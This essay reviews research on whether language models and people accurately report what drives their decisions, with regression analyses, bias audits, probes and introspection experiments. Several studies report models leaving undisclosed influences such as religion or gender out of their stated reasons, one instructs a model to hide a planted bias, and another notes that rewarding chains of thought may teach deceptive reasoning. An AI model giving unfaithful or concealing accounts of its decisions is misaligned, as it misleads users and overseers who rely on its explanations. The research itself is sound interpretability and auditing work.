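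For each type of choice, Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to fit a regression and another 100 to test it. Every problem came in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and swapped the labels A and B. Each model answered each version three times, giving 4,800 answers for fitting and 1,200 for testing. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a thinking setting, where the model reasoned at length before answering, and a non-thinking setting, for a total of eight settings.

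The regression estimates p, the probability that the model will choose option A:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Low, medium and high count as −1, 0 and 1, and each d is A's level on an attribute minus B's. The captured weights are β₁ to β₄, and β₀ allows for a general preference for whichever option has the label A. Each attribute contributes βd to the total. The regression predicts A if the total is positive and B if it is negative. The driver of the choice is the attribute with the most positive contribution when the prediction is A, or the most negative when it is B.

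Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety, 0.6 for durability and 0.4 for adherence (how well patients stick to the treatment), and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and adherence, two levels worse on safety and equal on durability. Efficacy contributes 1.2, adherence 0.4 and safety 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. The total of −0.2 gives a 45% chance of choosing A, so the regression predicts B. Safety has the largest effect on this prediction, even though efficacy has the largest weight.

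The regressions predicted 80.4% of the choices on the test problems. Giving all four attributes equal weight would have predicted 69.2%, so the models evidently gave some attributes more weight than others. However, the attribute a model named was the driver only 61.0% of the time.

Even a perfect account would have scored below 100%, because Freedman and Toni define the driver by the choice that the regression predicts. When the model makes the other choice, the driver counts against the option it chose, so the model would be unlikely to give it as a reason. A model that always named an advantage of its chosen option could therefore match the driver at most 80.4% of the time, and 61.0% is about three-quarters of that.

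Guessing one of the chosen option's advantages would also have identified the driver fairly often. If all levels are equally likely, a given option has only one advantage over the other in 56% of such pairs, and naming an advantage of that option then means naming the driver. The figure is somewhat lower for the options that models choose, which tend to have more advantages. Still, the models' accounts look less impressive compared with this kind of guess than with a random guess among the four attributes.

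In many of the mismatches, the two largest contributions were close in size. Freedman and Toni also identified the driver of each choice the model actually made. Models named something other than this driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were most alike, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the clearest driver. The regressions also added some uncertainty. Two alternative regressions gave nearly the same overall results, but one identified a different driver from the original in about 4% of cases and the other in about 7%.

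When the model and the regression identified different attributes, Freedman and Toni tested which mattered more by deleting each in turn and asking the model again. They did this for 314 disagreements across three settings. Deleting the regression's attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of them, and deleting the attribute the model had named changed it in 36.0%, so the regression was the better guide in these cases. Some of the changes must have been due to chance, because two answers to different versions of the same problem differed about 27% of the time even with nothing deleted. The named attributes may therefore have had less influence than the 36.0% suggests.

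The next table averages the results over the three types of choice.

| Model | Choices predicted, non-thinking | Choices predicted, thinking | Named the driver, non-thinking | Named the driver, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 81.5% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

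Three of the four models named the driver more often with thinking, for every type of choice. GPT-5-mini came close to its maximum of 85.5%. Ministral did worse with thinking, but its two settings were separately trained versions of the model. The thinking version's choices were much harder to predict, which alone would lower its score.

The format of the reply may explain the improvement. A model has to write its choice before the attribute, so a model that doesn't think first gives the attribute as an explanation after the fact. A thinking model can compare the attributes first and then report its conclusion. Freedman and Toni did not test this explanation or score the thinking text.

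Their results therefore concern a one-word reason, not a chain of thought. The models were told not to explain themselves and could name only one attribute, even if two had mattered equally, so leaving out the second is not an omission in the usual sense. The study did test for one kind of false claim by replacing a drug's durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on its label. Models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

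### Reasons in the models' own words

Models that can write more than one word make both kinds of error. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) audits how models choose hotels and compares their choices with 35,223 reasons they gave. It uses a keyword search to count how often the reasons mention each attribute, and estimates each attribute's share of the total influence on the choices. The rank correlation between how often attributes were mentioned and how much they influenced the choices ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across models, with a median of about 0.69.

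A hotel's position in the list had 4.1% of the influence, but no more than 0.7% of the reasons mentioned it. The number of reviews had 9.4% of the influence, and the reasons rarely mentioned it either. Brand had 2.0% of the influence, yet one model mentioned it in 55% of its reasons. Like the GPs who cited family history, this model often cited a respectable cue that had little effect.

The evidence that the explanations omit real reasons is more convincing than the evidence that they give false ones. Someone who reads that a hotel has an excellent location would not guess that its position in the list had helped it. But a mention of the brand may describe the hotel rather than give a reason for choosing it, and a keyword search can't distinguish the two.

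### Searching for cues that nobody listed

All of these studies covered only cues that the researchers had listed beforehand. Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for other cues. Their study includes the pair of loan applications that differ only in religion.

Their program sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and suggests features that might influence a decision, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. For each feature, the model writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it. Another model rejects features that can't be added or removed without changing something else, which eliminated 42% of the suggestions.

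The program then asks the model under test to decide on the original applications. If more than 30% of its chains of thought cite a feature as a reason, the program drops that feature, because the model already discloses it. For each remaining feature, the model decides on pairs of applications, one with the feature and one without. The program starts with 20 applications per group and doubles the number at each stage, until the result is clear, further testing looks pointless or the applications run out.

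Only pairs with different decisions are informative. Suppose a model makes different decisions on 150 of 2,500 pairs. In 100 of them it approves only the version with the feature, and in 50 only the version without it. If the feature had no effect, the split would be about even. McNemar's test compares the two counts and gives (100 − 50) / √150, or 4.1 standard errors, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The effect is (100 − 50) / 2,500, or 2 percentage points. The program sets a stricter standard for significance when it tests more features. It also drops a feature if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

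Arcuschin and colleagues used this method on seven models that screened job applicants, approved loans and admitted students. On each task, most of the models favoured women or members of ethnic minorities and usually did not cite this as a reason. No unmentioned gender or race effect went in the opposite direction. Unmentioned effects of all kinds ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. They were smaller than the 6 to 12 points that earlier researchers had found by hand on the same hiring data, perhaps because the models in the new study reasoned before deciding.

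The search also found influences that few auditors would think to test. Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.8 percentage points higher when applications suggested good English, and 4.4 points higher when the writing was formal. QwQ-32B was 4.0 points more likely to select applicants for interviews if they spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. Arcuschin and colleagues call any such effect a bias, whether or not it is unfair.

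Reasoning training did not seem to make models disclose more of what influenced their decisions. On the loan task, QwQ-32B and a related model without reasoning training had the same number of unmentioned biases, and the program dropped almost the same share of features for each model because the model had cited them (97.0% and 97.2%). Chua and Evans had found that reasoning models were more likely to disclose that they followed planted hints. The two results may not conflict, because disclosing the influence of a hint, such as a professor's advice, is different from disclosing a preference for women.

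To test the search, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise some feature, and either to hide this or to be open about it. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly dropped all 40 open ones.

The evidence that these features influenced decisions is stronger than the evidence that the chains of thought left them out. As with planted hints, some of the changes are due to chance, possibly as many as 100 of the 150 in the example above, 50 in each direction. But Arcuschin and colleagues checked all such pairs together.

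For Claude Sonnet 4, religion had an effect of 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 pairs. Together with the reported significance level, this implies that Claude made different decisions on roughly 350 pairs, with about 92 more in one direction than in the other. Religion must therefore have made the difference in at least about 92 pairs. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the 350, or about 44. Even if religion made the difference in all 44, Claude failed to cite it in about half or more of the cases in which it made the difference.

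The method also misses some misleading explanations. In one loan decision, Grok 4.1 Fast described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The program counts this as citing the details, so if they did influence Grok's decisions, the program would treat Grok's denial as a disclosure. The program also drops any feature that a model often cites, so it can't find false claims.

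### Recognising a cue and using it

A model may identify a cue correctly without giving it any weight. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this with invented scenarios in which two sources disagreed, for example about where something was. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The model had to say which source had the better record in one request and choose between the two reports in another.

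Zhang and colleagues then swap the two records and leave everything else the same. They calculate how much more often the model chooses report B when B's source has the better record than when A's source does. A model that always chooses the report from the source with the better record scores 100 percentage points, and one whose choices don't depend on the records scores about zero. They measure the effect of the order of the reports in a similar way. The table gives results for seven of the 13 models and shows only the size of the order effect, not its direction.

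| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of the order of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points | 43.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points | 13.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points | 1.0 point |
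| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points | 0.2 points |

All seven models almost always identified the source with the better record, but the records' effect on their choices ranged from none to a complete reversal. The scenarios have no correct answer, so ignoring the records is not strictly a mistake. But Qwen3.5-27B's choices are hard to defend, because they were unaffected by the records and depended strongly on which report came first.

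Zhang and colleagues' results show that a model can correctly identify one source as more reliable in its chain of thought without that judgment affecting its answer. They don't show whether Qwen3.5-27B would have claimed to rely on the better record, because the researchers asked models to identify cues, not to give reasons for their choices.

The weight given to the records was easy to change in the two larger models. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points for Qwen3.5-27B. Organising the facts by source made little further difference, but adding a rule about how to weigh them raised the effect to 64.4 points. Qwen3.6-27B responded similarly, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B still ignored the records.

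Asking a model to explain its judgments could also change the weight it gives each cue, much as thinking aloud changed how students chose between gambles. Researchers should therefore estimate these weights from the same prompts they use to collect the model's reasons.

### Two lenses in series

Behaviour alone can't explain why a language model recognises a cue but doesn't use it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) suggests splitting the judge's half of Brunswik's lens model into two lenses. The first encodes the cues in a text as activations, the numbers inside the language model's network, and the second turns those activations into an answer. Psychologists have to infer both steps from a person's judgments, but anyone with access to a language model's network can measure the activations in between.

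Laubrock used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from the model's activations, to measure what those activations contained. If a probe separates true statements from false ones but the model's answers don't, the problem is in the second lens, between the activations and the answers. The measure of success, d′, is zero at chance and negative when a judge tends to call true statements false and false ones true.

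Some models had this problem with negation. They had to judge sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true because Bokaro is in India. Probes separated the true sentences from the false ones perfectly, with a d′ of 4.54, the maximum. But the answers of one model, Apertus 1.5, scored −0.88 before its developers trained it on example conversations. After that training, the answers also scored 4.54 while the probe's score was unchanged, so the training taught Apertus to use information it already had.

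Laubrock asked six models whether German texts were written by people or by AI, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Here too, training made the models' judgments worse. It lowered the d′ of their answers, a measure of how well they told the two kinds of text apart, by 0.34 on average. On short chat messages, probes had a median d′ of 1.35, while Gemma 3 12B's answers fell from −0.36 to −0.81.

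A lens model analysis of the chat messages used 34 properties of the text as cues. For Gemma 3 12B after training, G (the match between the judge's model and the outcome model) was −0.58. The captured weights showed that most of the trained models treated long words and a high share of nouns as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this collection relied more on verbs than the human ones did. The probes showed that better information was available to the models.

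A successful probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. Laubrock therefore used activation patching, copying activations from the original Apertus model into a trained version of it. When judging textbook summaries, the original scored 0.43 and the trained version scored −0.04. Copying the activations for the summary halfway through the network left the trained version near chance, at −0.11. Copying the activations for the question and the words after it, at the same depth, raised its score to 0.41. At that depth, the two versions differed in how they used the text to answer the question, not in how they represented the text.

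The lenses were less clearly divided earlier in the network, where the activations for the summary explained part of the difference. In another model, OLMo 2, training improved judgments of negated sentences partly by changing how the model represented the sentences themselves. Copying only the activations for those sentences at one layer from the trained version to the original produced 82% of the improvement.

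Laubrock also trained OLMo 2 on almost 2,000 news texts with correct labels. Its d′ on a separate set of newspaper articles rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 after training with random labels. On the chat messages, d′ fell to −0.58, because the cues that identify AI-written news are misleading in chats. The model's answers about the chats correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a probe that Laubrock had trained to detect AI-written news. The model had learned to use information it already had about news, and it used the same information to judge the chats.

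Laubrock measured the models' preference between one-word answers and did not collect reasons. A model that explains its answer produces both the answer and the explanation from its activations, but it may use different activations for each. If so, the explanation could omit a cue that shaped the answer or, without deception, include one that the model detected but did not use in answering.

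## Do people or models know more about their own reasons than an observer does?

A loan officer who says he refused an applicant because of her debts may be right without any special knowledge of himself. Lenders know that debts matter, so a colleague who had never watched him work could have given the same answer. To test whether his account draws on anything more, researchers can use an observer control. They ask an outsider what drove the decision and check whether the officer's own account is more accurate.

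### Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders

Nisbett and Wilson made the comparison with observers famous in a 1977 review. They argued that when people explain their own behaviour, they rarely consult a memory of how they reached a decision, and instead judge which causes sound plausible, much as a stranger would. If so, strangers should give the same explanations and make the same mistakes.

In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs doubled the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, and instead gave explanations such as "My mother uses Tide". When the researchers asked about the pairs directly,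 about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably affected them, but they often credited the wrong ones. People who had only heard a description of the experiment made similar guesses about which pairs would work. Both the guesses and the students' reports correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' real effects.

The students' mistakes were mostly omissions, but in another experiment people made false claims. They read an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns, and 86% of those who saw a passage about the baby's messy crib said it had increased the emotional impact. Readers whose copy lacked the passage reported just as much impact. When shown the passage afterwards, they predicted the same effect that the others had wrongly reported.

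Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the most detailed test. Women read a long file on an applicant for a crisis counsellor job, and the researchers varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant in four ways and said how each fact had influenced each judgment. Observers who had not read the file predicted how such facts would influence their own judgments. The table compares the women's reports with the real effects and with the observers' predictions.

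| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of reports with real effects | Correlation of reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The women were very accurate about what affected their judgments of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose predictions correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. Both groups did badly on the other three judgments. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a highly accurate report is no evidence of self-knowledge if outsiders can match it.

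Nisbett and Wilson applied the same standard to judgment analysis. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers had shown some insight into how they weighted cues, which Nisbett and Wilson considered almost the only evidence that people could report such weights accurately. But these professionals had learned in training how much each cue should count, and might have stated the same weights before seeing any cases. Nisbett and Wilson wanted researchers to also ask experts what weights an average colleague would use, and to credit them with self-insight only if their own stated weights predicted their decisions better than those did. The Plymouth GPs give some support to the suspicion that experts report what they were taught, since on two of three tasks they agreed with one another more in what they said than in what they did.

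### Objections to the 1977 evidence

The correlations in the job applicant study are less decisive than they look, because each covers only five facts. A correlation of 0.14 across five points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the women did have some access to their own reasons.

The study also compared averages. Each woman read only one version of the file, so nobody knows how the spilled coffee affected any particular reader. The averages suggest that the women were wrong overall, but a woman might still have known better than an outsider whether the coffee bothered her more than it would bother most people.

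A similar problem affects the most famous example in the review, in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nearly all denied that position had mattered. Suppose 40 of 100 shoppers choose the rightmost pair. About 25 would have chosen it even if position had no effect, so most of the 40 could be right that position made no difference to them. The group's choices show that position had an effect, but we can't tell from them which shoppers were mistaken.

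Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also accepted that the influences they tested may have been less important than the reasons people gave.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment tests the wrong kind of knowledge. On this view, introspection gives people access to the process of deciding, such as comparing two fabrics, but not to the psychological causes of that process. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants an accurate reason. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her wants to know what caused the refusal, and the officer may not know that even if he can describe his deliberations perfectly.

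### People choosing for themselves

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence for self-knowledge. Members of the American public made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes. They then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. Earlier researchers usually assumed that everyone used a weighted sum of the attributes. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of simpler strategies, such as going by a single attribute or counting the attributes on which each option was better. Only about 40% of participants seemed to use the full weighted sum.

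Morris and colleagues correlated each participant's nine stated weights with the captured ones. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which made their policies easy to describe, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82. When Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists' average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80.

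The study also used observers as a control. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and had to work out that person's weights, with a cash bonus for accuracy that the participants had not been offered. Observers still did worse than participants. Their average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, lower by 0.17 and 0.25 respectively. The participants therefore knew something that observers could not easily work out from the choices or from general knowledge.

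People may know more than observers about their own reasons without having direct access to the decision process. A woman may know from experience that she hates small homes, and mention size for that reason. Morris and colleagues tested this explanation indirectly. Observers similar in age and background to the person they were judging did no better than other observers, and people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their own weights. The researchers accept that these results don't rule the explanation out.

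The results also conflict less with Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review than they seem to, because the review accepted that people know their own intentions and what they paid attention to. Someone who decides to choose by price can report that intention later without observing any hidden process. Participants in the new study saw every attribute in a labelled table and were told at the start to notice how they were choosing. No table listed an option's position as an attribute. People may be good at reporting the considerations they weigh deliberately but poor at noticing influences they would never count as reasons.

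This would explain some of the disagreement in the wider literature. Evans Cameron (2026), in *Thinking About Thinking*, reviewed 62 papers published since 2016 and found that people are rarely completely unaware of how they make decisions. But it's unclear how well the figures for homes apply to professionals. People choosing a home haven't been taught how much the kitchen should matter, whereas GPs have learned a list of risk factors and may recite it when asked for their reasons.

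### Planting a policy in a language model

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on language models. This test had the advantage that the researchers gave the models their policies, so they knew that no one could guess those policies from common sense.

The study used 100 invented decision-makers, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character always took the option with the higher weighted sum. Macbeth might have a weight of −80 for ceiling height and 30 for natural light, leaving aside the other three attributes. On scales from 0 to 1, condo A scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for light, while condo B scores 0.2 and 0.4. A's total is −80 × 0.9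 + 30 × 0.8 = −48 and B's is −80 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.4 = −4, so Macbeth chooses B, the darker condo with the lower ceiling.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples showed the options and the choice, but not the weights. The trained models made 50 new choices on behalf of each character, and the researchers used regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the policies well.

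The researchers then measured the stated weights. In a fresh conversation, they asked a model to imagine that it was, for example, Macbeth choosing between two condos, and to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute without announcing a choice. They asked ten times for each character and averaged the answers. Across all 500 attributes, the correlation between stated and captured weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

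The design rules out two easy explanations. Someone relying on common sense would say that Macbeth likes high ceilings, but the random weights were as likely to make him prefer low ones. A model also couldn't infer the weights from its choices, as a person might, because it made those choices in separate conversations and had no record of them when it gave its report. To check whether common sense still helped, Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the characters' choices. The original models' answers correlated with the trained models' captured weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

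In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models to give better reports, using the planted weights of 50 characters as the correct answers. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. A third experiment tested whether this training also helped with preferences that nobody had planted. The models chose for 100 new characters, for example which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, based on their own ideas of what each one would like.

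| Model | Planted policies, before report training | Planted policies, after | Unplanted preferences, before report training | Unplanted preferences, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The results in the last two columns are encouraging, because experimenters did not plant most of the influences that people want a model to disclose. But these results are harder to interpret. If a model chooses Jean Valjean's cereal by common sense, it can use the same common sense to guess the weights, and so could an observer. Some of the improvement might also come from learning how to use the scale. For example, a model that had treated the weights as measures of importance could learn from the training examples that an unwanted attribute needs a negative weight.

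Plunkett and colleagues point out that the trained models' correlations are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people. The two figures measure slightly different things, since the human figure averages a separate correlation for each person, while the models' figure is a single correlation across all the characters. The models also had to answer a direct question about five named attributes, so the results show what a model can report when asked, but not what it would mention unprompted in a chain of thought.

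### Introspection or a stored fact?

A person can know that he is allergic to nuts because he feels his throat swell or because his doctor told him years ago. Both may be accurate, but only the first involves noticing something as it happens. The models' reports could come from something they detect while choosing, or from a fact about Macbeth that they stored during training. Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test which. Training a model to act on certain weights may simply have taught it to state them too.

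Another reason for caution is that their scores for planted policies could come from imperfect recitation of what the model had learned about each character. A model that recited the planted weights perfectly, with no knowledge of its own choices, would score 0.84 or 0.87, which is how closely the planted weights matched the captured ones. All the scores for planted policies are lower.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) sets two conditions for calling a report introspection. The first is privileged access, which means the report must depend on the model's internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The second is that the model must represent something about those states, not just react to them. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal number gets too large. The message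 might always be correct, but the rule would not be examining itself any more than a smoke alarm does. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the input, but note that the models' reports may draw on stored self-knowledge rather than on monitoring a choice as it happens.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the planted-policy experiment on open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and looked inside them. Partway through training, the largest model's captured weights already correlated at 0.82 with the planted ones, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the captured ones. After three times as much training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Two smaller models learned to choose well but ended up with stated weights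 that correlated negatively with their captured ones. Evidently, a model can learn a policy long before it can describe it, and some models learn one without ever being able to describe it.

Atkinson and colleagues then compared accurate and inaccurate reporters that chose equally well. They taught 32 new characters' preferences, one at a time, to both the early and the late version of the large model. They stored each lesson in a small add-on to the network and estimated how much every part of the add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. They then calculated a similarity score, where 1 means that both tasks drew on the same parts in the same proportions. The score averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

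They also ranked the parts by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and tested the model on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the add-on's effect. This is direct evidence that their choices and reports shared a cause, which correlations between weights cannot provide. The method works better for groups than for single models, because the two sets of similarity scores overlap. An accurate model with a low score may be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which gives the right reasons through a process unrelated to its choices.

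Whether the accurate reporters were introspecting depends partly on how introspection is defined. Atkinson and colleagues count a report as introspective if it is accurate and arises from the process it describes. Singh and colleagues would also require the model to monitor itself, since a stored preference can shape both a choice and a report without any monitoring. For someone who has to rely on the report, whether it shares a cause with the choice seems to matter more than whether it counts as introspection. If choices and reports depend on separate stores of information, later training could change the choices but not the reports, and the model would go on describing a policy it no longer followed. A shared store makes this mismatch less likely, though nobody has shown that it prevents it.

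### Models as observers of other models

At least one study of machine introspection has kept Nisbett and Wilson's most important control, a test of how well an outsider would do, although some commentators have complained that this research dropped it. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions, and found that each model predicted itself better than other models could, even after those models were trained on the same facts. However, a model might be hard for others to predict simply because it is unlike them.

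*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) deals with this by testing 21 open models, some of them nearly identical. For instance, two versions of one model differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A model with special access to itself should predict its own behaviour better than it predicts the behaviour of a nearly identical model.

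One of the experiments used pairs of sentences that differed by a detail that made one of them ungrammatical. Song and colleagues measured each model's preference directly, by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked each model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. They then correlated each model's answers with its own direct preferences, to test self-knowledge, and with the direct preferences of every other model.

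A model's answers predicted its own direct preferences better than they predicted those of very different models. But the more alike two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's preferences, and a model predicted itself no better than a nearly identical model, effectively an observer, would have. The models couldn't have failed just because they misunderstood the questions, since their answers about grammar were mostly correct.

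Song and colleagues' result is the closest machine counterpart to Nisbett and Wilson's, but it concerns a different kind of knowledge. They tested whether models could report their own linguistic preferences, rather than the cues that had led to a decision. They also didn't train the models to describe themselves, and such training made a large difference in Plunkett and colleagues' study.

Singh and colleagues compared models with a much simpler observer. Earlier researchers had given models prompts containing a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the models' activations favoured what they already knew. The models then had to predict, from worked examples, whether this strength was low, medium or high. Google's Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a basic classifier that saw only two names from each prompt, such as "France" and "Rome",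 was right 57% of the time. The classifier had no access to the activations, so a model could match Gemma's score without any self-knowledge.

The complaint has more force against the planted-policy experiment. The original GPT-4o was an observer of a kind, with the same general knowledge as the trained model but no experience of the characters' choices, whereas Morris and colleagues showed their observers every choice. GPT-4o-mini would be an equivalent observer for GPT-4o, because it had learned from the same examples. If GPT-4o-mini's stated weights matched GPT-4o's captured weights as well as GPT-4o's own stated weights did, GPT-4o's reports would contain what anyone could learn from the examples. If GPT-4o did better, particularly where its choices departed from the planted weights, that would be much stronger evidence that it knew something about itself.

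### Showing people their captured weights

Training a model on accurate reports resembles cognitive feedback, in which researchers show people the weights captured from their own judgments. The loan officer who gave 25 of his 100 points to years at an address would learn that he had never used that cue. He could then correct his account, or decide that the cue should matter and start using it. Either change would bring his stated and captured weights closer together, but only the first would make his account of his old policy accurate.

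Feedback can make self-insight look better than it is. If researchers show the officer his weights on Monday and ask for them on Tuesday, he only has to remember the chart. He may also find a convincing explanation for whatever the chart shows, as one of Slovic's stockbrokers did when he saw graphs of his own ratings. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, and researchers then secretly switched the faces and asked them to justify the choice. People often gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. They might defend a false chart of their weights just as readily.

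Plunkett and colleagues avoided the memory problem by testing the models on characters whose weights had not appeared in the report training. In a comparable study, doctors would see their weights for migraine drugs and then estimate their weights for cholesterol drugs. If the feedback improved their accounts of how they chose cholesterol drugs, they would have learned something about describing their decisions, not just the weights they were shown. They might simply have learned to give more cues a weight of zero, but even that would help people who claim to use ten cues and use only four.

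### Explanations that help someone predict

Most people who read an explanation are observers themselves, and they may care more about how useful it is than about where it came from. Mayne and colleagues' prediction test assesses this usefulness by comparing observers who see only a case and the model's decision with observers who also see the model's explanation.

Suppose observers correctly predict 70 of 100 related decisions without a model's explanation and 79 with it. The explanation has removed 9 of the 30 errors, or 30%. Another model can serve as an observer control by explaining the same decision. If its explanation helps just as much, the first model has contributed nothing an outsider couldn't. Mayne and colleagues report that models' own explanations helped more than those written by other models, which suggests that the models had some advantage in explaining themselves.

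The result depends on which related cases the researchers choose. If an applicant's religion changed a decision but the explanation mentions only her debts, the explanation will still help observers predict decisions about applicants with different debts. The omission will make their predictions less accurate only if some of the related cases change her religion. An explanation can therefore do well on this test and still leave out the influence that a regulator would most want to know about.

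Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose turning this kind of test into a training method. Developers normally reward a model for each answer separately. Pres and colleagues would also reward it for giving answers that fit together. A function φ looks at a set of related questions and answers and gives 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. In one version of the proposal, the model is trained to maximise

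usual training score + λ × average value of φ

where λ sets how much consistency counts. For a chain of thought, developers would change the factor that the text calls decisive and ask again. If the model says that it refused a loan because of the applicant's debts, it should give a different answer when the debts are small. If it refuses her anyway, φ is −1.

Consistency alone is not enough, because a model could achieve it by being so vague or cautious that nothing it says could conflict with what it does, so Pres and colleagues want to keep the usual training score alongside φ. They acknowledge that too much weight on consistency could make a model rigid, and cite evidence that consistency training can make a model more likely to flatter users. Like the loan officer after feedback, a model can also become consistent by changing either its account or its behaviour. Pres and colleagues see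 uses for both, but changing its behaviour to match its account does not make a model better at describing what it did before.

Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers also consider it unsafe to reward the chain of thought directly in advanced models, because this may teach the models to write deceptive reasoning. Plunkett and colleagues hope that training a model to describe its decisions in answer to separate questions would make its chains of thought more faithful without that risk, but they have not tested this.

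The check that Pres and colleagues describe is also better at catching false claims than omissions, because it changes only the factors named as decisive in the chain of thought. If both debts and religion were necessary for a refusal, and the model mentions only debts, reducing the debts will reverse the decision, as the explanation implies. The model will be scored as fully consistent, and nothing in its training will encourage it to mention religion.

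## Which methods carry over, and how would a combined test work?

People remember the cases they have judged, and nobody can edit their thoughts. Many methods for studying experts work around these two limits. Neither limit applies to language models, but studying them raises other problems.

| Method | What it assumes | Does this hold for people? | Does this hold for models? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
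| Independent-cue designs with regression | Judges treat unusual cases like ordinary ones, and the regression includes every effect that matters | Partly, as some cases look odd | Partly, as models may notice a test and also respond to wording | Carries over with changes |
| Repeated cases | Earlier answers don't affect later ones | Only if people forget the case | Yes, in separate conversations | Carries over |
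| Stated-weight ratings | Judges can put their policies into numbers | Partly, as people overrate minor cues | Partly, and the numbers may differ from the reasons in a chain of thought | Carries over with changes |
| Policy recognition | Judges remember how they decided | Partly | No, as a new conversation contains no earlier decisions | Does not carry over |
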